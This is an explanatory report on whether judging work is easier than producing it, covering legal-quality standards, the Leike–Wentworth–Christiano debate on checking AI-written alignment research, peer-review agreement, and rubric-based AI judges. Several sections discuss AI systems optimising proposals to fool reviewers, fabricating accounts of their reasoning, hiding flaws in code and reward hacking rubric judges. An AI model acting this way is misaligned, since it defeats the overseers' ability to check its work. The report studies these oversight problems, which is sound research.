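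These studies can't show that plainer writing wins cases. A lawyer with a strong case has less need for words like "clearly", and a client with money can hire a better writer who also picks better arguments. The features are easy to count, but deleting every intensifier from a brief would improve its score without improving its argument. The conflicting results on readability also suggest that any effect depends on the kind of court.

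### How courts judge lawyers' work

In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a lawyer had done his job properly. His client, David Washington, had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida and been sentenced to death. The lawyer had chosen to stress Washington's remorse and his acceptance of responsibility, which the judge was known to respect. He called no character witnesses and asked for no psychiatric report, partly to stop the prosecution from responding with damaging evidence. Washington argued that this representation was inadequate.

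He lost. The court held that a defendant must prove two things:

1. The lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness.
2. There is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the errors.

Judges must presume that the lawyer acted reasonably, because even the best defence lawyers "would not defend a particular client in the same way". The court also warned against hindsight, which makes any losing strategy look like a mistake. It called strategic choices made after thorough investigation "virtually unchallengeable".

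The first part of the test sets a deliberately low bar. A choice passes if a competent lawyer could have made it, even if most lawyers would think it inferior. The test is stricter about preparation, since a lawyer who never investigated can't claim to have made an informed choice. It is easier for an outsider to check whether she interviewed a witness than whether she was wise not to call him.

In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a lawyer handling an appeal need not raise every reasonable argument her client wants, because leaving out weak arguments is part of her skill. In *Smith v. Robbins* (2000), it said that a client can challenge such an omission, but will generally succeed only if the omitted argument was clearly stronger than those in the brief. To apply that rule, a judge has to compare the brief with a hypothetical one that includes the omitted argument.

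A client who loses money through a lawyer's mistake can sue for malpractice. Suppose Ms Ortiz's lawyer files her claim a day after the legal time limit and the court dismisses it. A clerk with a calendar can confirm the mistake. But Ms Ortiz usually also has to prove that she would have won against Mr Reed, so a second court hears about the ice, the email and the two days. Lawyers call this a *case within a case*. If the mistake was a late appeal, a judge typically works out how the appeal should have ended. Either way, the court checks the effect of the lawyer's work by redoing the case.

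The rules on evidence in malpractice suits make a distinction similar to the one in the table. Ms Ortiz would normally have to call another lawyer as an expert witness to explain what a competent lawyer would have done. American courts generally waive this requirement when the mistake is obvious to a layperson, and the standard example is a missed deadline. They don't waive it for a complaint that the lawyer led with the wrong argument. Many courts also refuse to hold a lawyer liable for a reasonable choice on an unsettled question of law, even one that turned out badly, as long as the lawyer did the research.

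### Trials of AI-assisted legal writing

Researchers who want to know whether AI improves legal writing can't wait for court decisions, so they ask lawyers or law professors to mark the work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, in which law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4 and the researchers marked the results blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently.

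Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues followed this with *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), which tested the reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. Each of 127 students did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, in random combinations. The tasks included writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). LawNext (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved quality on four of the six tasks. Under the trial's registered plan, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, law professors would use detailed rubrics to score accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7. The overall measure would be the average of these scores, so a well-organised memo could have scored fairly well even if it was wrong on the law.

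Schwarcz and three colleagues posted a trial in April 2026 involving about 100 students, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. The students combined legal materials, applied rules and revised the analysis. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that students who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it, but that using AI to revise carried risks. If students can use AI to revise good work into worse work, they can't always tell which version is better.

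In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors wrote answers to a set of 40 questions about contract law, then compared whole answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from language models. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that the AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, against 12% of the human ones. *From Process to Evidence* accepts this method for the study's educational purpose, but not as a test of reliability. The professors were choosing the answer they preferred, and a short explanation of contract law doesn't require the strategic choices that a brief does.

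Comparisons closer to real advocacy have been less careful. Bloomberg Law's *Can AI Argue a Supreme Court Case Better Than a Human Lawyer?* (2026) reports that Adam Unikowsky, who has argued thirteen cases before the Supreme Court, gave a language model the briefs from one of them, had it answer the justices' questions and compared its answers with his own. He knew which answers were his, and the justices never heard the AI's. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?* (2026), the appeal lawyer Myron Moskovitz gives his expert opinion that AI briefs are well researched and logically organised but that experienced lawyers are still better at strategy and persuasion. He did not test this view in an experiment.

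Some of what graders reward has also become a weaker sign of quality. In *The brief on my desk is good* (2026), James Mixon, the managing attorney at a California appeal court, writes that good prose used to be evidence of a lawyer's skill because lawyers couldn't produce it without doing the thinking. He argues that AI has broken this link. Readers who took clear writing as a sign of sound reasoning now have to check the reasoning itself.

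No published study appears to have shown that briefs scored higher on a measure of quality also do better on an independent test. A study could randomly assign many judges to different briefs for the same side of the same mock case, then check whether the briefs that graders had scored higher won more often. Using the same case would remove differences in the facts and the opponent, and using many judges would average out differences between them. The study would still measure only how well a brief persuades, and a brief that persuades by hiding a contrary decision would do well unless somebody found the decision.

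## Without a formal check, is judging work easier than producing it?

Most work has no proof checker or good set of tests, but people judge it all the time. They send back soup they couldn't have cooked and give up on novels they couldn't have written. Researchers in *AI alignment*, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about how far such judgements can be trusted. Some hope to hand much of their research to AI systems, which makes sense only if they can judge research more easily than they can produce it.

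### The case that judging is easier

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is generally easier than producing it. Besides NP problems, he gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match, although few of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, even on how nice they are to hold. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. If those assessments carried no information, Leike argues, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

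Some of these examples support his case better than others. Football has a formal check, because the rules define what counts as a goal and the crowd can read the scoreboard. An employer has often done the job herself, and then assessing the work takes less time than doing it but no less skill. The smartphone is the best of the three examples, because its owner learns how long the battery lasts by using the phone, without needing to know anything about batteries.

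Like Wentworth's critics on hidden flaws, Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a bug is easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, argues more broadly that verification is much easier than generation in almost every field of research and development. He bases this on practical experience in those fields, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a discussion with Wentworth the same year, he said the gap is very large in mathematics, physics and computer science, even where nobody has written a formal statement. He thought it was much smaller in fields that rely on complicated judgements, and placed alignment somewhere in between.

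### Chairs, fridges and air conditioners

John Wentworth, who made the halting argument, takes the opposite view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, chair, fridge or flip-flops, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix a fault that doesn't affect what people buy.

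One of his examples is a badly arranged desk. The screen is at an awkward angle, but the person using it adjusts her neck without thinking. The pain comes hours later, and she has to investigate to find the cause. He and Christiano had also argued about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps. The owner feels the cold air from the machine but may never notice the warm air coming in.

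Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI. He thinks the work will have important faults that they don't know to look for.

Several replies accuse Wentworth of changing the subject. They say he attacked the claim that checking is easy, when the claim was only that it is easier than making. One critic says that hidden faults in a fridge would matter to the argument only if building a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing the faults. Another points out that he can tell whether a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make one. A third says that Wentworth has misread Christiano, who thinks, for example, that it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

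The evidence from household goods is also thin. One reader reports that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he had missed, the reverse of Wentworth's experience. Wentworth agrees that researching many products in depth could test the question properly, but says it would be expensive.

His reply to the main objection is that every product has some properties that are easy to check, and a buyer can safely outsource those, but they rarely include everything she cares about. He argues that with a powerful AI system, one property that is both essential for safety and hard to check would be enough to rule out delegating the work.

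The critics are right about the comparison, since none of his examples shows that checking a chair is harder than making one. But a buyer who can't make chairs can't choose to make one instead. If checking is much easier than making, she saves a lot of effort by delegating, but she can still accept bad chairs too often to rely on what she gets.

### Credence goods

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying from those she discovers by using the product. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence* qualities, which she cannot judge even after normal use. Products and services with important credence qualities are now called credence goods.

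| Kind of quality | When the buyer can judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before buying | The size of a phone's screen |
| Experience | While using it | How long the battery lasts |
| Credence | Not in normal use | Whether the appendix that a surgeon removed was diseased |

Darby and Karni give the example of having an appendix removed. A patient who recovers from the operation feels the same whether or not she needed it. Similarly, a car runs just as well after a mechanic replaces a part that was working. In both cases, the expert who does the work also tells the customer what work she needs, which gives him an opportunity to cheat. Competition limits the cheating because he benefits from a good reputation, but customers can't reliably punish cheating they don't detect.

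Several earlier examples fit this description. The users of a website can see that the photographs load but not whether their passwords are safe. A client knows whether she won her case but usually can't tell what her lawyer's brief contributed. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out. Wentworth's desk is a borderline case, since its owner feels the pain but doesn't connect it with the screen. Many products have all three kinds of quality. A phone's owner can judge its screen and its battery but not the security of its software, so Leike and Wentworth can both be right about the same phone.

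Specialists can check some credence qualities that a customer can't. A pathologist can examine the appendix under a microscope and report whether it was diseased. She doesn't need to know how to operate or to take the surgeon's word, so she is an independent verifier with a different skill from the generator's. A laboratory can likewise test a supplement. No such test exists for a lawyer's choice of arguments, so a client who wants a second opinion has to ask another lawyer.

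### Arguments that look better than they are

Alignment research often takes the form of an argument, and people can find a wrong argument convincing. Wentworth raised this objection in 2022 in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's proposal to build an AI system just good enough to help with alignment research. Wentworth wrote that selecting the proposals reviewers like also selects the ones that fool them.

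He supports the objection by counting. Of all possible ten-page documents, a certain number would look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, and far fewer would also be good. Another participant suggested figures to illustrate this: 2^200 proposals that look promising, of which 2^100 are correct. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would then be correct with probability

2^100 / 2^200 = 1/2^100

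or about one in 10^30. If five years of study by an expert cut the promising proposals to 2^150, the chance would still be only about one in 10^15.

Christiano replied that the same count would show that almost everything a human researcher writes is persuasive but wrong. The count also ignores how good the reviewer is. He agreed that fooling someone is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he thinks doing good work soon becomes easier when the review is long and well-informed critics are looking for holes. Wentworth answered that human authors have an advantage the count leaves out, because they can observe their own reasoning and have grounds to trust it. Readers of an AI system's proposal see only what the system has written, and it could also invent a plausible account of its reasoning.

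Christiano has the stronger argument about the count. Nobody picks documents at random, so the number of bad proposals that look good is weak evidence of how often a particular author will write one. The count is more relevant to a system trained only on reviewers' approval, because training reinforces whatever they approve.

Leike also argues that if alignment research is no easier to judge than to produce, the field is in trouble even without AI, because a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else and every developer would have to find the solution again. A participant in the 2022 discussion replied that people are more likely to be convinced too easily by informal arguments with hidden flaws, citing the history of philosophy and of cryptography. Another added that a human proposal may contain honest mistakes but is unlikely to have been designed to hide them. Researchers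 could therefore judge each other's work well enough and still misjudge work that an AI system had optimised to please them.

Christiano and his critic then argued about cryptography itself. Christiano thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. The critic guessed that designing AES, a cipher used worldwide, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that researchers had already put into learning which attacks a cipher must withstand. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure, and he suspected that anyone who could prove such things would find designing a secure cipher trivial by comparison.

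His example shows that the hours spent on a review can greatly understate the work behind it, because most of that work went into learning what to look for. But designers need that knowledge as much as reviewers do, and people can reuse it to judge many ciphers. So the example doesn't show that judging AES was harder than designing it.

Leike accepts several limits on his claim. He thinks it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad alignment proposal. That would matter most, because an AI system can replace good proposals that people reject by mistake. He hopes that if people have AI assistance with both tasks, they will be better at judging proposals than at writing them. He also notes in his 2022 post that reviewing code is harder for someone who doesn't dare run it. If the code may contain a deliberately hidden flaw, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw.

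He is more worried about philosophy. In a reply to readers of *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a forum link to the same post, he wrote that he isn't sure evaluating philosophy is always easier than generating it. He could more easily imagine a charismatic AI-written manifesto that nobody can refute than a false technical claim that is equally hard to refute. He expects that preventing the worst outcomes will require solving only a few new philosophical problems. The reader who had raised the point answered that even a few could be a serious obstacle.

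### How often experts agree

Both sides of this dispute argue mostly from examples. A different kind of evidence comes from having experts judge the same work separately. Suppose two assessors each pass or fail every piece of work, and that each piece has a correct verdict. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share *D* of the work, their average error rate must therefore be at least

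*D* / 2

This is only a minimum. When the assessors agree, they may both be wrong, and nothing in the figures would reveal it.

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has run this experiment twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 10% of the submitted papers to two independent committees. They revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees reached the following decisions on 166 papers.

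| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. If each paper had a right verdict, their average error rate was at least 13%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39%, so the reviewers did considerably better than chance.

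*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021. Annual submissions had risen more than fivefold, but disagreement was slightly lower, at 23.0%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports nearly the same figure for 2021, from simulated pairs of committees with three reviewers per paper.

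Leike treats these results as evidence that judging work is easier than producing it. He estimates that writing a paper for the conference takes more than 1,000 hours and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agree on 77% of decisions. He calls this incredibly high and contrasts it with the 70% to 80% agreement among the people who rated answers for OpenAI. But 77% lies within that range, and committees choosing at random would agree about 61% of the time.

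He also says that committees agree 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 results, in which each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other had picked for a "spotlight", an honour given to about 3% of submissions. The 94% may include all the papers that neither committee picked. If each committee picked 3% of the papers with no overlap, they would still agree on the other 94%.

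The experiment does support Leike's claim that judging a paper takes much less time than writing one. It doesn't show that judging takes less skill, because most reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves.

When conference committees disagree about a paper, neither is necessarily wrong, because they can accept only a limited share of papers and many near the borderline may be about equally good. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective differences between reviewers. They also compared the scores with the papers' later citation counts. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, 680 of which they traced to later versions, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality,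 and acceptance may itself affect them, but they are a check that doesn't come from the reviewers.

People grading essays have disagreed even more. In 1961 Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton asked 53 readers, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, to sort 300 student essays into nine grades, without giving them any standards to follow. Every essay received at least five different grades, and about a third received all nine. A wide spread is easy to get with 53 readers, so the correlation between pairs of readers is more informative. It averaged 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

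Adding readers makes the result more consistent. If two readers' grades have a correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the average grades of two separate groups of *k* readers:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.31 between individual readers, the average scores of two groups of ten would correlate at about 0.82. An examiner could reach almost any level of agreement by hiring enough readers. But if most readers preferred long words to clear reasoning, both groups would favour the same bad essays. Diederich's readers fell into five camps with different priorities, such as ideas, organisation or correct grammar. Averaging their scores produces a compromise between the camps but doesn't show that any of them is right.

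Clearer standards and more expert graders help, but graders still often disagree. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark based on real tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a nursing care plan. Experienced members of each occupation compared a professional's work with a model's, without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, the graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time. A task took a professional about seven hours on average, and reviewing the result took just under two hours. As with conference papers, reviewing was faster than doing the work, but the reviewers came from the same profession as the people who did it.

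Disagreement among experts also limits how well anyone can measure another verifier. Suppose a developer tested a perfect verifier of conference papers against a committee that was wrong 13% of the time. The verifier would score 87%. A flawed verifier that shared the committee's tastes could score higher, and the developer would then choose it over the perfect one.

One way round this is to plant the flaws. In his talk, Leike proposes taking a real answer, having a person or an AI system introduce a subtle flaw, and showing assessors either the original or the altered version. The experimenter knows where the flaw is, so she doesn't need a second expert to measure how often assessors find it. This is mutation testing applied to people, and it has a similar weakness. Members of Leike's audience objected that planted flaws may look different from natural ones, and that assessors may learn to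 recognise them.

### Checking AI-produced research

Research is an important case because AI companies have begun to automate it. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI claimed that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", particularly with assistance. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, which quotes the claim, objects that alignment research is currently difficult to evaluate. In a post from the same year, Leike conceded that researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of theoretical work is real progress.

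In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can check the results. *Empirical* research makes predictions that people can test by experiment. Neither experiments nor formal methods can check *conceptual* research, so readers can only think about it and decide whether it seems right. The distinction doesn't depend on how much thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith's definition makes it empirical because astronomers could compare it with the orbit of Mercury.

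He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part. Alignment researchers can run experiments quickly and can inspect or change any part of an AI model, which a biologist studying a living brain can't do. He expects the conceptual part to be harder, because people have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone, as in philosophy and political debate. Alignment researchers need some of this conceptual work, such as the overall argument that a new system is safe to use.

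Carlsmith also observes that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective finds a detailed, consistent alibi convincing partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from someone far cleverer than the detective should convince him less. Readers of research likewise consider who wrote it and how. This kind of assessment depends on who or what produced the work, and it becomes less reliable when the author is an unfamiliar AI system.

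Some alignment research goes further than ordinary experiments and produces a single score. *Alignment is not solved*, a post that Leike published in January 2026, lists several such measures. One is the *performance gap recovered*, which applies to experiments where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Let *w* be the weak model's accuracy, *c* the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers, and *s* its accuracy when trained only on the weak model's answers. The score is

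(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If a weak model gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model that could reach 80% gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers, the training method has recovered three quarters of the gap. An AI system can propose a hundred training methods, and a program can, without understanding them, rank them by the share of the gap they recover.

The program can do this only because the experimenters have an answer key, which they hid from the training method. The purpose of the research is to supervise AI systems on problems that have no answer key, and someone still has to judge whether a method that recovers 75% of the gap in the experiment would work on those problems. Anthropic's August 2026 work on automated researchers also scored them on measurable targets, so the same question applies to its results.

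Leike reports that Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks" but made little progress. He doubts that this will prevent the automation of alignment research, because decisions that depend on a researcher's taste take up only a small part of the working day. He suggests that if models lack taste, they could try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments.

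A commenter on the post questions whether such decisions can be separated from the rest. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, and nobody can check every choice. The commenter also argues that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If one model did most of a field's research, its mistakes would recur throughout the field, and repeating an experiment with the same model might reproduce them. Repetition protects against chance results, but the commenter is right that it can't correct a misjudgement about what the experiment means.

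The most direct test so far is two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026, in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer too harshly. The judges had also done the research themselves, so the case studies don't show whether someone who couldn't have done it would have noticed what was wrong.

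## Can rubrics, AI judges and critics serve as independent verifiers?

Kirgis and colleagues found judges who had already done the work, but developers can't do that for the millions of answers a model writes during training. Instead, they have experts write down in advance what good work contains, ask a language model to judge the work, or have one AI system criticise another's work before a judge decides.

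### A checklist for a legal memo

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring work. Suppose that before Ms Ortiz sues, her lawyer asks two trainees to each write a memo on whether Mr Reed is liable for her fall. A senior lawyer who knows the case writes six criteria, and a language model scores both memos against them.

| Criterion | Weight | First memo | Second memo |
|---|---|---|---|
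| States the duty to keep shared paths reasonably safe | +9 | yes | yes |
| Warns that the remark about ice in *Dunn* doesn't bind the court | +8 | yes | no |
| Mentions the email sent two days before the fall | +6 | yes | yes |
| Warns that the lease limits Mr Reed's liability | +5 | no | yes |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | +2 | yes | yes |
| Cites a decision that does not exist | −10 | no | no |

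*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a scoring formula that suits this example. Ignoring minus signs, a memo's score is the total weight of the good points it includes and the bad points it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the points. The first memo scores 35/40, or 87.5%, and the second scores 32/40, or 80%.

The model needs little legal knowledge to mark most of these rows. For the one about *Dunn*, it only has to find a sentence warning that the remark isn't binding, because the senior lawyer did the legal reading when she wrote the criterion. Her rubric is an answer key for a question that has many good answers. For the last row, though, the model has to look the decision up, because it can't tell from the memo alone whether the decision exists.

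Suppose the first memo also tells Ms Ortiz that she has three years to sue, when the limit is two. No criterion covers the time limit, so the memo still scores 87.5%, even though she could lose her whole claim by following it. The senior lawyer would probably notice the mistake if she read the memo herself, but she left it out of the rubric because she didn't expect a trainee to make it.

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 500 legal and 600 financial tasks, each with such a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to +10. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain everything the marker needed to know. Independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria are sound, but experts who mark each criterion as right or wrong may not notice that one is missing.

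Akyürek and colleagues also had two experts and several models mark the same answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts agreed with each other at 0.589, while the small model o4-mini agreed with them at 0.603 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. So a small model can agree with an expert on whether an answer meets a criterion about as well as a second expert can. The comparison doesn't show that answers with high scores contain good advice, because the experts were marking criteria, not whole answers.

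In the small Thai study *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 bar exam answers. All 29 markers gave similar scores on the ten answers for which the rules settled how to mark. On the other five, where the rules left this open, one examiner disagreed with the other two. Most of the models scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Five answers are very few, but the result suggests that a developer who chooses the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts may be taking one side of an open legal question without knowing it.

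### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no single right answer. RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has only one criterion, that the answer is correct. Rubrics can also supplement a formal check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty steps which a check on the final answer would miss.

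In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rubric scores given by GPT-4o-mini. They compared sources of reward on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives an overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge gives an overall mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
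| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The reference answers made a clear difference, with or without a rubric. A rubric also helped without reference answers, perhaps because it made the judge consider each point separately. But GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the HealthBench results, so part of the improvement may only reflect that model's scoring biases. Gunjal and colleagues also report a smaller relative gain, of up to 7%, on multiple-choice science questions, which is easier to trust because those questions have an answer key.

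Mahmoud and colleagues tested this worry. They trained the same small model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge, and a panel of three leading models then re-marked the answers. By the panel's standard, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria before training. For the training period, the researchers looked only at credits that the model had just started to earn. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

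The undeserved credits fell into three roughly equal groups. The judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, a memo that discusses *Dunn* and ice might get credit for a warning it doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a test for such errors that deletes the passage meeting a criterion and has the judge mark the answer again. The judge sometimes still gives the credit. Training compares each answer with others to the same question, so one undeserved credit can turn a penalty into a reward.

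A stronger judge makes fewer of these mistakes, but it can't grade what the rubric leaves out. After the medical training with the stronger judge, the panel's models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they could see the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

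This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding a fault. An expert who can list the facts a good answer should mention still can't list every way an answer might mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is limited because the panel consists of AI models and the researchers ran each kind of training only once. Still, the panel's preference for the shorter answers is hard to dismiss, since earlier studies mostly found that AI judges favour long ones.

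*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training, so that the model can't fit its answers to a fixed list. This may reduce over-fitting, but it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *MetaRubric* revises the rubric in response to the model's answers. In principle, it could add the missing time limit after a memo got it wrong, but only if something recognised the error.

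### AI judges with the same blind spots

An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, with or without a rubric. In law, its agreement with experts varies. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI judge with four legal experts on 50 computer-written appeal judgments. The correlation between their scores was 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent with the real one, but only 0.45 for the facts. *BriefMe* (2025) concludes that its AI judge rated parts of legal briefs more reliably than the experts it recruited, but one of the benchmark's own authors made that assessment, so it was not independent.

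A judge with good agreement figures may still add little, because its value depends on which errors it catches. Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, 80 of them right. The table compares four judges.

| Judge | Verdicts that are right | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the generator, which accepts every answer | 80% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
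| Better model that shares half of the generator's errors | 90% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Independent judge, right 80% of the time | 80% | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Independent judge, right 70% of the time | 70% | 56 | 6 | 90% |

The copy judges 80% of the answers correctly but adds nothing, because the answers it accepts are no more likely to be right than those in the whole set. The weakest independent judge leaves a set with a slightly higher proportion of right answers than a judge that is right 90% of the time. That independent judge also rejects 24 right answers, which may be acceptable if the generator can easily write more.

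Real models' errors are not independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

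Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the other models' answers. The marking model overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. This second error is a serious obstacle to checking work beyond the judge's ability, because a judge that relies only on its own answer can't recognise a better one.

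*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias when models judged written answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against a key, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

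Newer models haven't solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers for which they already knew the better one. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges, as a measure of how much evidence its votes contain. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges.

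If two judges each make 80 errors on the same 1,000 answers and those errors are unrelated, the second judge would catch about 74 of the first one's errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would catch only about 32.

Adding weaker judges to a panel can bring in different errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone. However, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models matched expert marks more closely than the best single model did.

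Changing the kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for yes-or-no decisions and found that both tended to be wrong on the same items. The results don't show whether the two kinds of model share a fault or whether some of the human labels were doubtful.

A judge may also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers, including their own, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect, and showing the judges which model had written each answer changed it by only about 8%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that the preference extends to other models from the same family.

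Some of this apparent favouritism may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that models make mistakes on hard questions, which are also hard to judge. To separate error from favouritism, it compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similar model. A developer can avoid self-preference by using another model as the judge, but that won't remove mistakes the two models share.

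### Critics

Critics are based on the idea that a flaw is easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out. In his 2023 talk, Leike described an early experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries, including flaws the researchers had planted in some of them. People who saw criticisms written by a language model found more flaws, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle.

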